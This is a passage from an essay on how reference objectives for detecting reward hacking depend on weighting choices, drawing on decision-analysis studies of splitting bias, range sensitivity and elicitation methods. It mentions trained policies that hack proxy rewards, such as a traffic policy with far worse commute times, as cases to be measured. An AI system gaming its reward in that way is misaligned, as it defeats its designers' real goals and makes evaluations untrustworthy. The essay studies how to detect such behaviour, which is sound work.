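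Leaving well-being out of the reference hides the harm but doesn't cause it. The reference score rises from 9 to 14.1 over the whole path, so a researcher who compared the end with the start would find no reward hacking, even though utility has fallen and well-being has dropped from 7 to 0.

This kind of error is hard to notice when the same people write the proxy and the reference, as in Pan and colleagues' simulators, because they may forget the same attributes in both. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result suggests that the forgotten attributes are the most at risk, since an agent has a strong incentive to run down anything its proxy leaves out. None of the published pandemic formulas penalises deaths directly, so comparing them cannot show whether a policy allowed avoidable deaths.

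An incomplete reference can also make a system look like it is reward hacking when it isn't. By the midway point, the system had reached the best state available, but a researcher who cared only about diversity and well-being would have seen the reference score fall from 14 to 10 while the proxy rose, which is the usual sign of reward hacking. The 2022 diabetes result may be another example, because the reference valued safer blood sugar only through the cost of emergency visits.

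### Attributes split into parts

A longer list of attributes helps protect against omissions, but it also changes the weights. If an analyst replaces "safety" with three kinds of safety, the three together should get the weight that safety had before. In practice, they usually get more, an effect called the splitting bias.

Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight the attributes in trees that all had the same three objectives. The objectives were described by three, four, five or six attributes, so some parts of a tree could be more detailed than others. People gave significantly more weight to the more detailed parts. The bias appeared with several ways of asking, though it was somewhat smaller when the researchers inferred the weights from judgments of whole options. Weber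 and colleagues' explanation is that detail makes an objective more noticeable and easier to bring to mind.

The bias is hard to remove. In *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008) tested for it among local residents and students in a real decision about regulating a system of lakes and rivers. The researchers tried to reduce it with instruction and training, but Marttunen and colleagues note that it still appeared among people who had been told to avoid it. Some of the students treated the task as an arithmetic exercise in minimizing the bias.

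Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, offer a more exact explanation. They suppose that people start by dividing the weight equally among the attributes they are shown, then adjust towards what they really think, but not far enough. To test this, they asked employees of an electric utility to each weight the environmental and economic attributes of plans for expanding the power system, once with a flat list and once by working through the branches of a tree. The answers fitted the model, which can also be used to estimate the weights that a person would have given without the bias.

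Suppose someone adjusts exactly halfway. Each stated weight is then the average of the true weight and an equal share.

| Attribute | True weight | Stated weight, safety listed once | Stated weight, safety split into three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.50 (three parts at 0.17) |
| Travel time | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Comfort | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

With three attributes, the equal share is 0.33, and safety gets 0.37, halfway between that share and its true weight of 0.40. With five, the equal share is 0.20 and the true weight of each of the three parts of safety is 0.13, so each part gets 0.17 and safety gets 0.50 in total.

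This is enough to change the verdict on a policy. Suppose a baseline driver scores 0.8 on safety (and on each of its parts), 0.3 on travel time and 0.5 on comfort, while a trained policy scores 0.4, 0.8 and 0.5. The policy is slightly better under the true weights, at 0.565 to 0.550, and it also scores higher when safety is listed once. When safety is split into three attributes, the driver scores higher, at about 0.60 to 0.53, and the policy appears to have hacked its reward.

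Working through a tree from the top avoids some of this, because people decide how much safety matters as a whole before they look at its parts. But it can cause the opposite problem, giving each attribute in a crowded branch too little weight. Marttunen and colleagues looked for this in 61 real environmental and energy decisions, nearly all of which seem to have used trees in this way. They compared the largest and smallest branches in 103 sets of weights. In 71% of the sets, attributes in the smallest branch had more weight on average than those in the largest. This is consistent with a bias but doesn't prove one. People may have left their most important aims undivided, and as Marttunen and colleagues say, nobody can observe the participants' true weights.

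However, they found no sign that people give everything equal weight. Among the main objectives, the lowest weight averaged 0.15 and the highest 0.43. This is evidence against a crude version of Jacobi and Hobbs's idea, but not against the model itself, in which people with strong preferences still give quite unequal weights.

### What the averages conceal

A more serious objection to the evidence for the splitting bias is that most of the early experiments reported averages over large groups. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, argue that averages don't describe individuals. Averages also tend towards equal weights. If three people give weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 but disagree completely about the order, each attribute averages 0.33, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that they were all anchored on equal shares.

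Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, gives an example from an experiment with two objectives, one with four attributes and the other with two. On average, people gave the objective with four attributes about half the weight when they judged it as a whole, and 0.64 when they weighted its attributes separately. One of these people gave it 0.77 and 0.79 respectively, which is practically no change.

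The early experiments found that splitting an attribute changed the average weight, so it must have changed some people's weights. But the averages couldn't show how many people were affected, or whether their weights all changed in the same direction. Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen (2001), in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, looked at individuals and found that splitting an attribute could either raise or lower its weight.

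Jacobi and Hobbs's model has difficulty explaining the decreases. If people always start from equal shares and adjust by the same fraction, splitting an attribute can only raise its total, because its parts together start with a larger share. Pöyhönen and colleagues propose instead that people's numbers mostly express a ranking. People know which attribute matters more, but not by how much, so they fall back on convenient numbers such as 100, 90, 80 and 70, or 70, 40, 20 and 10. The analyst then rescales the numbers to add up to 1, treating the gaps between them as real differences in importance.

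Suppose two people both rank safety first, then travel time, then comfort. If the analyst splits safety into two parts, each part may matter less than travel time or comfort, and so drop to the bottom of the list. The person who counts down by tens gives safety 100 out of 270 points before the split (0.37) and a combined 150 out of 340 afterwards (0.44). The person who uses the steeper numbers gives it 40 out of 70 before (0.57) and a combined 30 out of 140 afterwards (0.21). Splitting safety raises its weight for the first person and cuts it by more than half for the second, even though they agree on the ranking throughout.

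This makes the bias harder to correct. An analyst could estimate the shortfall and undo it if everyone adjusted too little from equal shares, but if people are mostly reporting a ranking, their answers don't contain the information needed to recover the true weights. Pöyhönen advises deliberately splitting an attribute during the interview and, if the weights change, asking the person to explain the inconsistency. A researcher who writes a reference alone can do the same by listing safety once and then in parts, weighting both lists afresh, and checking whether the same policies still count as hacking.

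## Why a weight means nothing without a range

The commuter in the first section preferred the back road until the analyst changed the worst commute under consideration from 60 minutes to 50. The highway then ranked higher, although the trips were the same, because the analyst mistakenly left the weights unchanged.

### The range rule

Let Rᵢ be an attribute's range in natural units, such as minutes or dollars, and let kᵢ be its weight. If the attribute's score rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over that range, an improvement of one unit adds 1/Rᵢ to the score and kᵢ/Rᵢ to the overall value. If the commuter's preferences stay the same, a minute must stay worth the same, so kᵢ has to change in proportion to Rᵢ to keep kᵢ/Rᵢ constant.

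With a range of 40 minutes and a weight of 0.5, each minute saved is worth 0.5/40, or 0.0125. Each dollar saved is worth 0.3/10, or 0.03, so the commuter would pay about 42 cents to save a minute. When the analyst cut the range to 30 minutes and left the weight at 0.5, the implied price of a minute rose to 56 cents, even though the commuter had said nothing to suggest that time was now worth more.

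To keep the price at 42 cents, the analyst has to multiply the weight on time by 30/40, which gives 0.375. The three weights now add up to only 0.875, and dividing each by that total gives 0.43 for time, 0.34 for cost and 0.23 for braking. The back road wins again, by 0.531 to 0.480. In general, if Rᵢ is the old range and rᵢ the new one, the new weight is

kᵢ′ = kᵢ(rᵢ/Rᵢ) / Σⱼ kⱼ(rⱼ/Rⱼ)

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, also derive the rule for curved scores. The weight must change in proportion to the share of the old score range that the new range covers, which may differ from the share of the natural units. On the glucose risk curve that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues print, the penalty is about 0 at a blood sugar of 139, 10 at 216 and 25 at 280. Shortening the range from 139–280 to 139–216 keeps 55% of its length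 but only 40% of its penalty, so the weight (before rescaling) should fall to 40% of its original value.

A statement such as "health matters twice as much as money" doesn't specify a weight until we know how much health and how much money the speaker has in mind. Baron (2000) notes in *Measuring value tradeoffs* that Keeney calls insensitivity to range "the most common critical mistake".

An analyst who knows both ranges can correct the weights without asking more questions. Harry Otway and Ward Edwards did this in 1977 when they evaluated sites for nuclear waste. Their experts had often set weights with much wider ranges in mind than the sites covered, so Otway and Edwards recalculated the weights with the formula. This only works if someone has recorded the original range.

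### How far people adjust

The alternative is to tell people about the new range and ask for new weights. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, tested how well this works, and they devised the range sensitivity index to measure it. Let k be an attribute's weight before the range changes, k* the weight it should have afterwards, and k̂ the weight a person actually gives it. The index is

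RSI = [k̂/(1 − k̂) − k/(1 − k)] / [k*/(1 − k*) − k/(1 − k)]

Each fraction is the attribute's weight divided by the combined weight of the others. When only one range changes, this fraction should change by the same factor as the range. The commuter's time range shrank to three-quarters of its length, so the fraction should fall from 1 to 0.75. A commuter who lowered the weight on time only from 0.5 to 0.48 would reduce the fraction to 0.92, giving an index of 0.31. Full adjustment gives an index of 1 and no adjustment gives 0. If the weight moves in the wrong direction, the index is negative.

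Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt had already run two simple experiments. In the first, psychology students weighted six attributes of apartments and six attributes of sites for natural gas plants. The instructions told them to take the ranges into account. The researchers then changed one range in each problem (for example, the apartments had 0 to 15 break-ins a year instead of 0 to 20) and asked for the weights again. Twenty students followed the instructions well enough to give usable answers, for a total of 40 revised weights. Of these, 19 moved in the right direction, 16 moved in the wrong direction and 5 did not change. Only one of the 40 was correct. The required changes were mostly small, so some of the students' changes may be noise.

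The second experiment was much easier. The researchers told 34 students that the experimenter gave a car's gas mileage a weight of 0.667 and its heaviness 0.333, and that someone had found a way to double every car's mileage. This doubles the range of mileage, so the weights should become 0.8 and 0.2. Twenty-four students said that the weights shouldn't change, and five gave the right answer. Another group read instructions saying that the weights should change, and 14 of them wrongly lowered the weight on mileage while 7 correctly raised it. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suspect that the wording of these instructions confused people.

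Later studies found more adjustment, but still too little. Monat (2009) collects their results in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*. Von Nitzsch and Weber's experiments gave an index between 0.17 and 0.75, and a 2005 study by Karen Gedenk and Henrik Sattler gave one between 0.07 and 0.73. The mean was 0.34 in both.

Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, found that how much people adjust a weight to the attribute's range depends on how they are asked for it. Participants considered jobs with salaries from $25,000 to $35,000 and vacations of either 10 to 20 days or 5 to 25. When people rated how important each attribute was, doubling the vacation range made almost no difference to the weights, and the range sensitivity index was 0.12. The index was 0.62 for swing weights, where people compare a move across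 one attribute's whole range with a move across another's. It was highest, at 0.63 to 0.78, for trade-off weights, which the analyst works out from how much of one attribute people would give up for another.

Fischer's explanation is that people notice ranges more when the question makes them compare gains on different attributes. *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* (Lin, 2013) found a similar pattern. Weights from direct ratings and from the analytic hierarchy process, a popular method in which people compare attributes two at a time, adjusted less than swing and trade-off weights. Even in Fischer's best result, the weights fell about a fifth short of the full adjustment.

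Monat lists a 1991 study by Jane Beattie and Jonathan Baron among the failures because attribute weights did not respond to the range in five of its six experiments, but Baron's own account suggests the opposite. Participants rated whole options that varied on two attributes, and in most cases the rate at which they traded one attribute for the other stayed the same when the ranges changed. The theory requires this, because kᵢ/Rᵢ should stay constant. The exceptions were attributes such as exam grades, where the range carries information. If a teacher grades on a curve, ten extra marks are worth more when the whole class is within 30 marks of each other.

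The result gave Beattie and Baron hope that rating whole options would avoid the problem, but in 1994 Barbara Mellers and Alan Cooke found range effects in similar tasks, including one about how far apartments were from campus. Baron later grew more pessimistic because of a related problem. In an online experiment, 53 people said how much more they would pay for a product at a nearer store. To save an hour of travel, they would typically pay about $16 more for a $90 CD player and $29 more for a $270 television. They seem to have judged the extra cost as a proportion of the price.

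People can also be insensitive to amounts when they aren't asked for weights. Baron describes a 1995 study in which people said they would pay only 20% more for a car safety device that cut the risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than for one that cut it by 4 in 100,000.

Ranges affect choices as well. *Range-Dependent Attribute Weighting in Consumer Choice* reports a laboratory experiment that varied the prices of high- and low-quality versions of several products. Price increases that widened the range of prices led to more purchases, and the average participant would pay around 17% more after the experimenter added a seemingly irrelevant option. A wider range made each dollar count for less, as it does when someone keeps a weight fixed while the range grows. This makes it harder to treat under-adjustment as a mere arithmetic error. If people's choices also depend on the range, they may not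 have a single trade-off for a reference objective to capture.

### Three cars

Under-adjusting the weights often does no harm. In Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's first experiment, the students' revised weights gave a different best option than the correct weights did in only 3 of 40 cases. Monat constructs an example where it does a lot of harm, in which a buyer who cares mostly about price is choosing among three cars that cost nearly the same.

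| | Weight | Accord | Saturn | Cavalier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.7 | $16,100 | $16,000 | $15,900 |
| Miles per gallon | 0.1 | 26 | 23 | 22 |
| Performance (0–10) | 0.1 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Style (0–10) | 0.1 | 7 | 5 | 4 |

The analyst rescales each attribute so that the worst of the three cars gets 0 and the best gets 10. On price, the Cavalier gets 10, the Saturn 5 and the Accord 0, even though only $200 separates them. The Accord gets 10 on everything else. With the buyer's original weights, the Cavalier wins with a score of 7.0, compared with 4.1 for the Saturn and 3.0 for the Accord.

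But the buyer was thinking of a much wider range of prices when giving price a weight of 0.7. Monat takes this range to be $8,000. The three cars' prices span a fortieth of it, so the weight on price should shrink to 0.7/40, or 0.0175. Their scores for performance and style each span 3 of the 10 points, so each of those weights should shrink to 0.03. Monat's figures imply an original mileage range of 20 miles per gallon. The cars span 4 of these, so the weight on mileage should shrink to 0.02. Dividing each new weight by their total gives 0.179 for price, 0.205 for mileage and 0.308 each for performance and style.

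The table shows the scores with no adjustment, with a partial adjustment that Monat chose to illustrate the problem, and with full adjustment. We can also work out what the Accord's better mileage, performance and style are worth to the buyer under each set of weights. The Accord costs $200 more than the Cavalier, so it should win only if those advantages are worth more than $200.

| Index | Weight on price | Accord | Saturn | Cavalier | Value of the Accord's advantages over the Cavalier |
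|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 3.00 | 4.08 | 7.00 | $86 |
| 0.62 | 0.507 | 4.94 | 3.47 | 5.07 | $195 |
| 1 | 0.179 | 8.21 | 2.43 | 1.79 | $914 |

The Accord's advantages are worth $914 to the buyer under their real preferences, and an index of 0.62 still loses almost four-fifths of that value. The Accord wins only if the weight on price falls below 0.5, which requires an index above about 0.63. Fischer's swing weights would fall just short of that threshold, and the average participant in von Nitzsch and Weber's experiments would fall far short of it.

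The example is extreme because price has seven times the weight of any other attribute and varies by about 1%. But a similar situation could easily arise when comparing trained policies. Suppose safety has by far the largest weight and three policies are almost equally safe. If a researcher rescales each attribute so that the worst policy gets 0 and the best gets 1, a negligible difference in safety could decide the comparison.

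### Fixed scales

Monat thinks analysts should stop asking people to adjust their weights and should use a global scale instead of a local one, which scores each price against the other prices on offer. To build the global scale, the analyst asks a car buyer what price would be excellent and what price would be terrible. These two prices become the ends of the scale, and they stay the same when cars enter or leave the comparison. The buyer can then give ordinary importance weights, which also stay fixed.

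With $12,000 and $20,000 as the ends for price, the Accord gets 4.875 and the Cavalier 5.125, so the $200 between them makes a difference of 0.25 points instead of spanning the whole scale. If we also use 12 and 35 miles per gallon as the ends for mileage and leave performance and style as they are, the Accord scores 5.5 overall, the Saturn 5.0 and the Cavalier 4.9. Monat's totals are further apart, at 6.07 for the Accord and 3.90 for the Cavalier, partly because Monat still rescales performance and style to the range of the three cars.

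Monat tried both methods on 42 students and staff, using similar cars priced around $23,000. With global scales and importance weights, everyone's answers put the Accord first and the Saturn ahead of the Cavalier. With local scales and swing weights, 41 people's answers still put the Accord first, but six put the Cavalier ahead of the Saturn. In a similar experiment with televisions, the local method gave the expected order for the second and third choices 77% of the time, against 100% for the global method. The two methods did about equally well with electric guitars, where few people gave price much weight.

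These results depend on Monat's view that preferring the Cavalier is an error. The Saturn cost $100 more and offered one more mile per gallon and one more point for style, so a buyer on a tight budget could reasonably prefer the Cavalier. The swing weights for price are stronger evidence. Their median was 0.33 among people for whom the two methods disagreed and 0.11 among the rest, although the two groups gave price similar importance weights. This fits the idea that some people failed to lower the weight on price enough for a range of only $200.

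The case for local scales is that people can see the actual options, and small differences among them may be all that matters to the decision. Monat reports Fischer's argument that outcomes may look indistinguishable on a wide scale. A narrow range also makes it safer to assume that scores rise in a straight line, or that what someone wants on one attribute doesn't depend on the others. Imagining a wider range doesn't necessarily help, either. Von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on an "intuitive range" were no better than weights set over other ranges, though Monat objects that they never asked people to state the ends of a global scale.

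Global scales have a problem of their own, because people disagree about where the ends should go. In the car experiment, the price people called terrible ranged from $22,000 to $60,000, and the price they called excellent ranged from $10,000 to $22,000. Two people who give price the same weight may therefore value a dollar very differently. At least one participant's terrible price was lower than the price of every car in the experiment.

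The ends of a range can also change with time and experience. One of Monat's colleagues would have called 40 cents a terrible price for a gallon of gasoline in 1973 and $4 a terrible price in 2009. When people knew little about a product, such as electric guitars, they usually set the ends by imagining what might exist. People who write reference objectives for new AI systems will often have to do the same.

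So a global scale helps only if the analyst writes down its ends along with the weights. Swing weights work with a global scale if the analyst asks about swings across the global range, because a weight has to match the range used for scoring, whether that range is wide or narrow. This rule gives no reason for Monat's worry that combining the two would correct for the range twice.

### Ranges in trained rewards

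Machine learning researchers often rescale rewards because a reward that runs from 0 to 1,000 will swamp one that runs from 0 to 1. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020) illustrates this with an agent that chooses among three actions, each of which earns a reward on two objectives. The first objective had a weight of 0.1 and the second 0.9. When the researchers multiplied the first objective's rewards by 20, the agent switched to the best action for that objective, because a weight of 0.1 on rewards 20 times as large works like a weight of 2 on the original rewards.

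The usual remedy is to divide each reward by some typical size, which makes the meaning of the weights depend on the data used to estimate that size. *MORAL* (2022) learns a policy from demonstrations of each objective and divides each reward by the return that policy earns. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) generates a large set of answers from a language model before the main training and uses them to fix the scale of each reward. It freezes the scales because the statistics would otherwise shift as the model improved, changing the trade-off between rewards. But the effect of a weight of 0.5 on one of these rewards then depends on the spread of the starting model's answers, and a person who set the weight without seeing that spread could not have known how large the effect would be.

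*MO-GRPO* (2025) studies a training method that compares a model's answers to the same prompt, and finds that the method favours whichever reward varies most among those answers. Its remedy, reweighting the rewards according to their variance, prevented reward hacking in its experiments on translation and instruction following. By the range rule, though, the value of a unit of accuracy would then depend on how much accuracy varies among the model's current answers. If the answers became almost equally accurate, the reweighting would magnify the remaining differences, much as Monat's local scale magnified $200. That may be acceptable in a training signal, but a reference objective should apply the same trade-offs to every policy throughout training.

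Rescaling a reward can matter even when the stated weights stay fixed. *Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to produce programs that solve optimisation problems. Its reward divides by an estimate of the best achievable result. When the researchers replaced one part of that estimate with another plausible formula and kept the weights the same, the average pass rate fell from 97.8% to 70.4%. The size of this drop is very uncertain, because two of the three training runs fell below 60% while the third did as well as before.

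Designers without data have to guess the range. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' proposed method, a language model estimates the lowest and highest total that each feature could reach over a run. The method then collects preferences between imaginary outcomes within those limits. If the daily fraction of the population in critical condition can be anywhere from 0 to 1, its total over a 192-day run can be anywhere from 0 to 192.

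That range is enormous compared with the trade-off the method is meant to find. Under the pandemic formula, 192 days at the strictest stage is as bad as a critical-care total of 1.92, which is 1% of the guessed range. Someone who agreed with the formula would therefore have to give the full range of critical illness 100 times the weight of the full range of lockdowns. If the language model had guessed a maximum of 1.92, the same person should give the two equal weights. The experiments on range sensitivity suggest that few people would change their answers that much.

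Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues avoid part of this problem because they fit weights to the features in natural units and never ask anyone for an importance weight. The guessed range affects only which comparisons are available, and their method searches these for informative ones. They leave open whether people can reason sensibly about outcomes that could never happen. Shi and Knox also use invented outcomes, and choose differences large enough to be "meaningful to the evaluator". Their linear model implies that doubling or halving all the differences in a comparison would never change the answer. Baron's results with CD players and televisions cast doubt on whether this holds for real people.

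Even if the original range is sensible, optimisation can push outcomes far outside it. In the traffic simulator, the policy that Laidlaw and colleagues trained on the proxy scored about 25 times worse on commute time than ordinary human driving, so a range based on human drivers would be unlikely to include its score.

This example is inferred from the range rule, not taken from an experiment. Suppose a researcher builds a reference objective for a driverless taxi using data from human drivers, whose trips take 28 to 32 minutes and include 0 to 10 hard brakes. Passengers give time a weight of 0.4 and braking 0.6. The average human trip takes 30 minutes with 5 hard brakes. A policy trained only to shorten trips takes 20 minutes with 16 hard brakes. The researcher could score this policy in several ways.

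| Method | Human driver | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the straight lines beyond the range | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Limit every score to between 0 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Widen the ranges to include the policy, keep the weights | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Widen the ranges and adjust the weights | 0.40 | 0.56 |

The first and last methods make the policy look like an improvement, and the other two make it look like reward hacking. With the original ranges, a minute is worth about 1.7 hard brakes, so saving ten minutes makes up for 11 more hard brakes. If the researcher widens the ranges but keeps the weights, a minute is worth only 0.9 hard brakes, and the time saved no longer makes up for the extra braking. That method clearly breaks the range rule if the passengers were thinking of the human drivers' range when they gave their weights. If they were thinking of rides in general, the original ranges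 may be the wrong ones.

Extending the lines is consistent with the rule, but it assumes that the sixteenth hard brake bothers passengers no more than the first, and passengers might well start to feel sick before then. Limiting the scores avoids that assumption, but it makes a trip with 100 hard brakes no worse than a trip with 10. The human data can't show which choice is right, since no human trip beat the average by more than two minutes or included more than 10 hard brakes. The researcher would have to describe the policy's trips to passengers and ask whether they prefer those trips to their current ones.

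## Why different ways of asking give different weights

A researcher can put that question to passengers in several ways, and the wording affects the answer. Decision analysts have several procedures for getting weights from people. The results often differ, even when one person uses all the procedures within half an hour, although in theory they should be the same.

### Four procedures for one commuter

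Suppose the commuter from the first section cares only about time, which ranges from 60 minutes to 20, and cost, which ranges from $10 to $0. Scores rise in a straight line, as before.

In direct rating, the commuter divides 100 points between time and cost, and each share is a weight.

In swing weighting, the commuter imagines the worst possible trip, 60 minutes for $10, and chooses which attribute to improve to its best level first. The commuter gives that improvement 100 points and the other one fewer. The analyst then divides each score by the total to get the weights.

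In trade-off matching, the commuter compares a free 60-minute trip with a $10 trip and says how long the $10 trip would have to take for the two to be equally good. If the answer is 40 minutes, then saving 20 minutes, half the range of time, is worth $10, the whole range of cost, so time gets twice the weight of cost.

The analyst can also ask the commuter to choose between pairs of trips rather than to give numbers. The analyst then works out which weights best explain the choices. If the commuter is equally likely to choose a 30-minute trip for $9 or a 40-minute trip for $1.50, saving ten minutes must be worth $7.50 to them.

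| Procedure | The commuter's answer | Weight on time | Value of a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | 60 points for time, 40 for cost | 0.60 | 38 cents |
| Swing weighting | 100 points for time, 70 for cost | 0.59 | 36 cents |
| Trade-off matching | $10 for 40 minutes equals a free trip of 60 | 0.67 | 50 cents |
| Fitting to choices | Split evenly between the two trips above | 0.75 | 75 cents |

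These answers are invented, but real answers can differ in much the same way. Suppose a driverless taxi trained to be fast pays $4.50 in tolls to save ten minutes. The time saved is worth the toll under the weights from matching and choices, but not under the other two sets. Whether the taxi has hacked its reward then depends on which procedure the researcher used to write the reference objective.

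### Comparing the methods

*On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1997) reports an internet experiment with 407 people, mostly students. Each participant named three relevant jobs, picked two to five attributes, such as salary, and weighted them by five methods in random order. The methods were direct rating, swing weighting, trade-off matching, the analytic hierarchy process and SMART. In SMART, people give 10 points to the least important attribute and work upwards.

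For 31% of the participants, which of the three jobs ranked first depended on the method. All five methods gave the same full ranking for 56%.

In one group, the analytic hierarchy process gave the most important attribute 3.76 times the weight of the next, on average, while the other four methods gave ratios between 1.36 and 1.56 for the same people. If there were only two attributes, a ratio of 3.76 would give the more important one a weight of 0.79, and a ratio of 1.45, near the middle of the other methods' range, would give it 0.59.

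Much of this gap comes from how the method turns words into numbers. People choose phrases such as "strongly more important", which the usual scale converts to a ratio of 5. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen gave some participants a different scale, on which the same phrase meant 2.33. These participants chose the phrase almost as often (18% of the time, compared with 22% on the usual scale), so the analyst's conversion table largely determined how extreme the weights were.

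The other methods also restricted people's answers, though less obviously. In swing weighting, 62% of participants used only multiples of ten. This fits Pöyhönen's suggestion that people's numbers mostly express a ranking.

In trade-off matching, 35 of 373 people gave at least one answer implying that an attribute had no weight, such as saying that the highest salary was no better than the lowest. They may have misunderstood the question, since participants asked for examples, especially for this method.

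Fischer found that trade-off judgments gave the most important attribute more weight than direct ratings or swing weights did. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen could not reproduce the difference between trade-offs and swing weights. Among people who weighted five attributes, however, the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest averaged 4.78 for trade-offs and 3.54 for swing weights, a difference in the direction Fischer reported. Fischer's result is plausible but needs better support.

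Earlier experiments had also found disagreements between methods. In *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (1991), Borcherding, Eppel and von Winterfeldt had 200 people weight the attributes of possible nuclear waste sites by four methods. According to Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, weights from pricing out, which asks what each improvement is worth in money, did not correlate with the weights from any other method. Swing weights and ratio judgments similar to SMART agreed best.

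Two sets of weights can be highly correlated and still differ greatly. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen point out that the weights 0.03, 0.27 and 0.70 correlate almost perfectly with 0.31, 0.33 and 0.36, although the first attribute has almost no weight in the first set and about as much as the others in the second. However, different weights don't always change the decision. In a 1982 experiment by Schoemaker and Waid, four methods gave different weights but similar rankings of the options.

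Weber and Borcherding reviewed this research in 1993 in *Behavioral influences on weight judgments in multiattribute decision making*. They treat weighting as a kind of measurement that many factors can disturb, and argue that analysts have to know about these factors to reduce their effect. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen are less concerned, and conclude that practitioners can use any methods they like, as long as they use more than one and watch for these effects. That is sensible advice for someone choosing a job, but less reassuring for a researcher who uses one method once and then grades every policy by the result.

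### Choosing and matching

The weights differ most between choosing an option and stating what would make two options equal. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes an experiment from *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988) in which participants considered two highway safety programs. Program X saved more lives than program Y but cost more per life saved. When asked to choose between them, 67% picked X.

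Other groups saw the same problem with one number missing and filled it in to make the programs equally attractive. For example, some people filled in the cost of X, which was $55 million in the full problem. Anyone who wrote a lower figure, such as $40 million, implied that X was not worth $55 million and that Y was the better program. Only 4% of the answers implied a preference for X. If the groups were otherwise alike, at least 63% of people would have favoured different programs depending on the question.

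Tversky and colleagues call this the prominence effect, meaning that the more important attribute counts for more in choice than in matching. They argue that choosing encourages people to look for a reason, and "it saves more lives" is easy to defend. Filling in a missing number instead forces people to think about how much money a life is worth.

Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found the same pattern with more kinds of questions. People favoured the option that was better on the most important attribute more often when they chose between options or said how strongly they preferred one than when they matched options or put a money value on each. Ratings fell in between.

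The units of the answer also matter. Slovic and others propose that an attribute gets more weight when people answer in the same units, an idea they call scale compatibility. Baron's online shopping experiment shows how large such an effect could be. Baron also asked the people who would pay about $16 to save an hour how much longer they would travel to save $20 on the CD player. They typically accepted about half an hour, which values an hour at about $40. (Baron's discussion gives the direction of this difference the other way round, but the published averages show this one.)

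Scale compatibility would explain the gap, since money counts for more when people answer in dollars. People may also have been reluctant to give up much money or time. Either way, a researcher who asked only one of these questions would get a precise value for an hour that could be wrong by a factor of two and a half.

### When one person gives two answers

If one passenger values a minute at 30 cents and another values it at 60 cents, each may have a definite reference objective, and the difficulty is deciding whose to use. But when the same passenger gives both answers, that passenger's own reference objective is uncertain.

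The highway safety experiment compared different groups, so it can't show which individuals would have changed their minds. Slovic had addressed this in 1975 by asking people to make pairs of options equally attractive and later having the same people choose between them. If people had matched the options correctly, their choices should have been evenly split. Instead, they tended to choose the option that was better on the more important attribute.

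The best-known cases of one person giving conflicting answers come from gambling. In an experiment at a Las Vegas casino, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people two bets. The safer bet had an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The riskier bet had a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. People chose the two bets about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safer bet then set a higher selling price for the riskier one.

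That result might only mean that people chose at random, since both bets are worth nine chips on average. A later experiment by Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, which involved no risk, is harder to dismiss. People chose between $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years. They chose the earlier payment 74% of the time, but put a higher cash price on the later one 75% of the time. Careless answers would pull both figures towards 50%, but they wouldn't produce large majorities for opposite payments.

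Economists tried hard to make these reversals disappear. Grether and Plott listed 13 objections, including that participants behaved strangely because the experimenters were psychologists. They ran their own experiment to address these objections, and people still reversed their preferences. Later researchers eliminated the reversals in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The participants may have discovered what they really wanted or learned to avoid the penalties.

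### Whether there is a weight to find

Slovic concludes that people often construct their preferences while answering the question, particularly when the options are complex or unfamiliar. He illustrates this with a joke about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third, whose view Slovic thinks the evidence favours, insists that "they ain't nothing till I call them".

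Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) similarly argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people build preferences from reasons and values, and that some of these values may have no common scale. A person may know that privacy and safety both matter without having any rate at which to trade one for the other.

Alternatively, people may have fairly stable weights and report them badly. Baron's work fits this view better, because Baron argues that how well an outcome serves someone's goals depends on what happens, not on which other options they considered. If so, the trade-off between an hour and a dollar shouldn't depend on how the question is asked, and the different answers are measurement errors.

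These errors may be systematic. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) propose that people keep the same underlying values but combine them differently for different tasks. In their experiments on gambles, attractiveness ratings under certain conditions looked like the sum of a probability score and a prize score, while prices looked like the product of the same two scores. Suppose a safe bet scores 0.9 for probability and 0.2 for its prize, and a risky bet scores 0.3 and 0.7. Adding favours the safe bet by 1.1 to 1.0, and multiplying favours the risky one by 0.21 to 0.18, so the same person would rate the safe bet as more attractive but put a higher price on the risky one.

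If the commuter has stable weights, an analyst specifying the reference objective could find out whether the taxi was right to pay the toll by asking better questions. If the commuter instead constructs a weight while answering, a close case may have no right answer until the commuter decides, and the analyst's question helps determine that decision.

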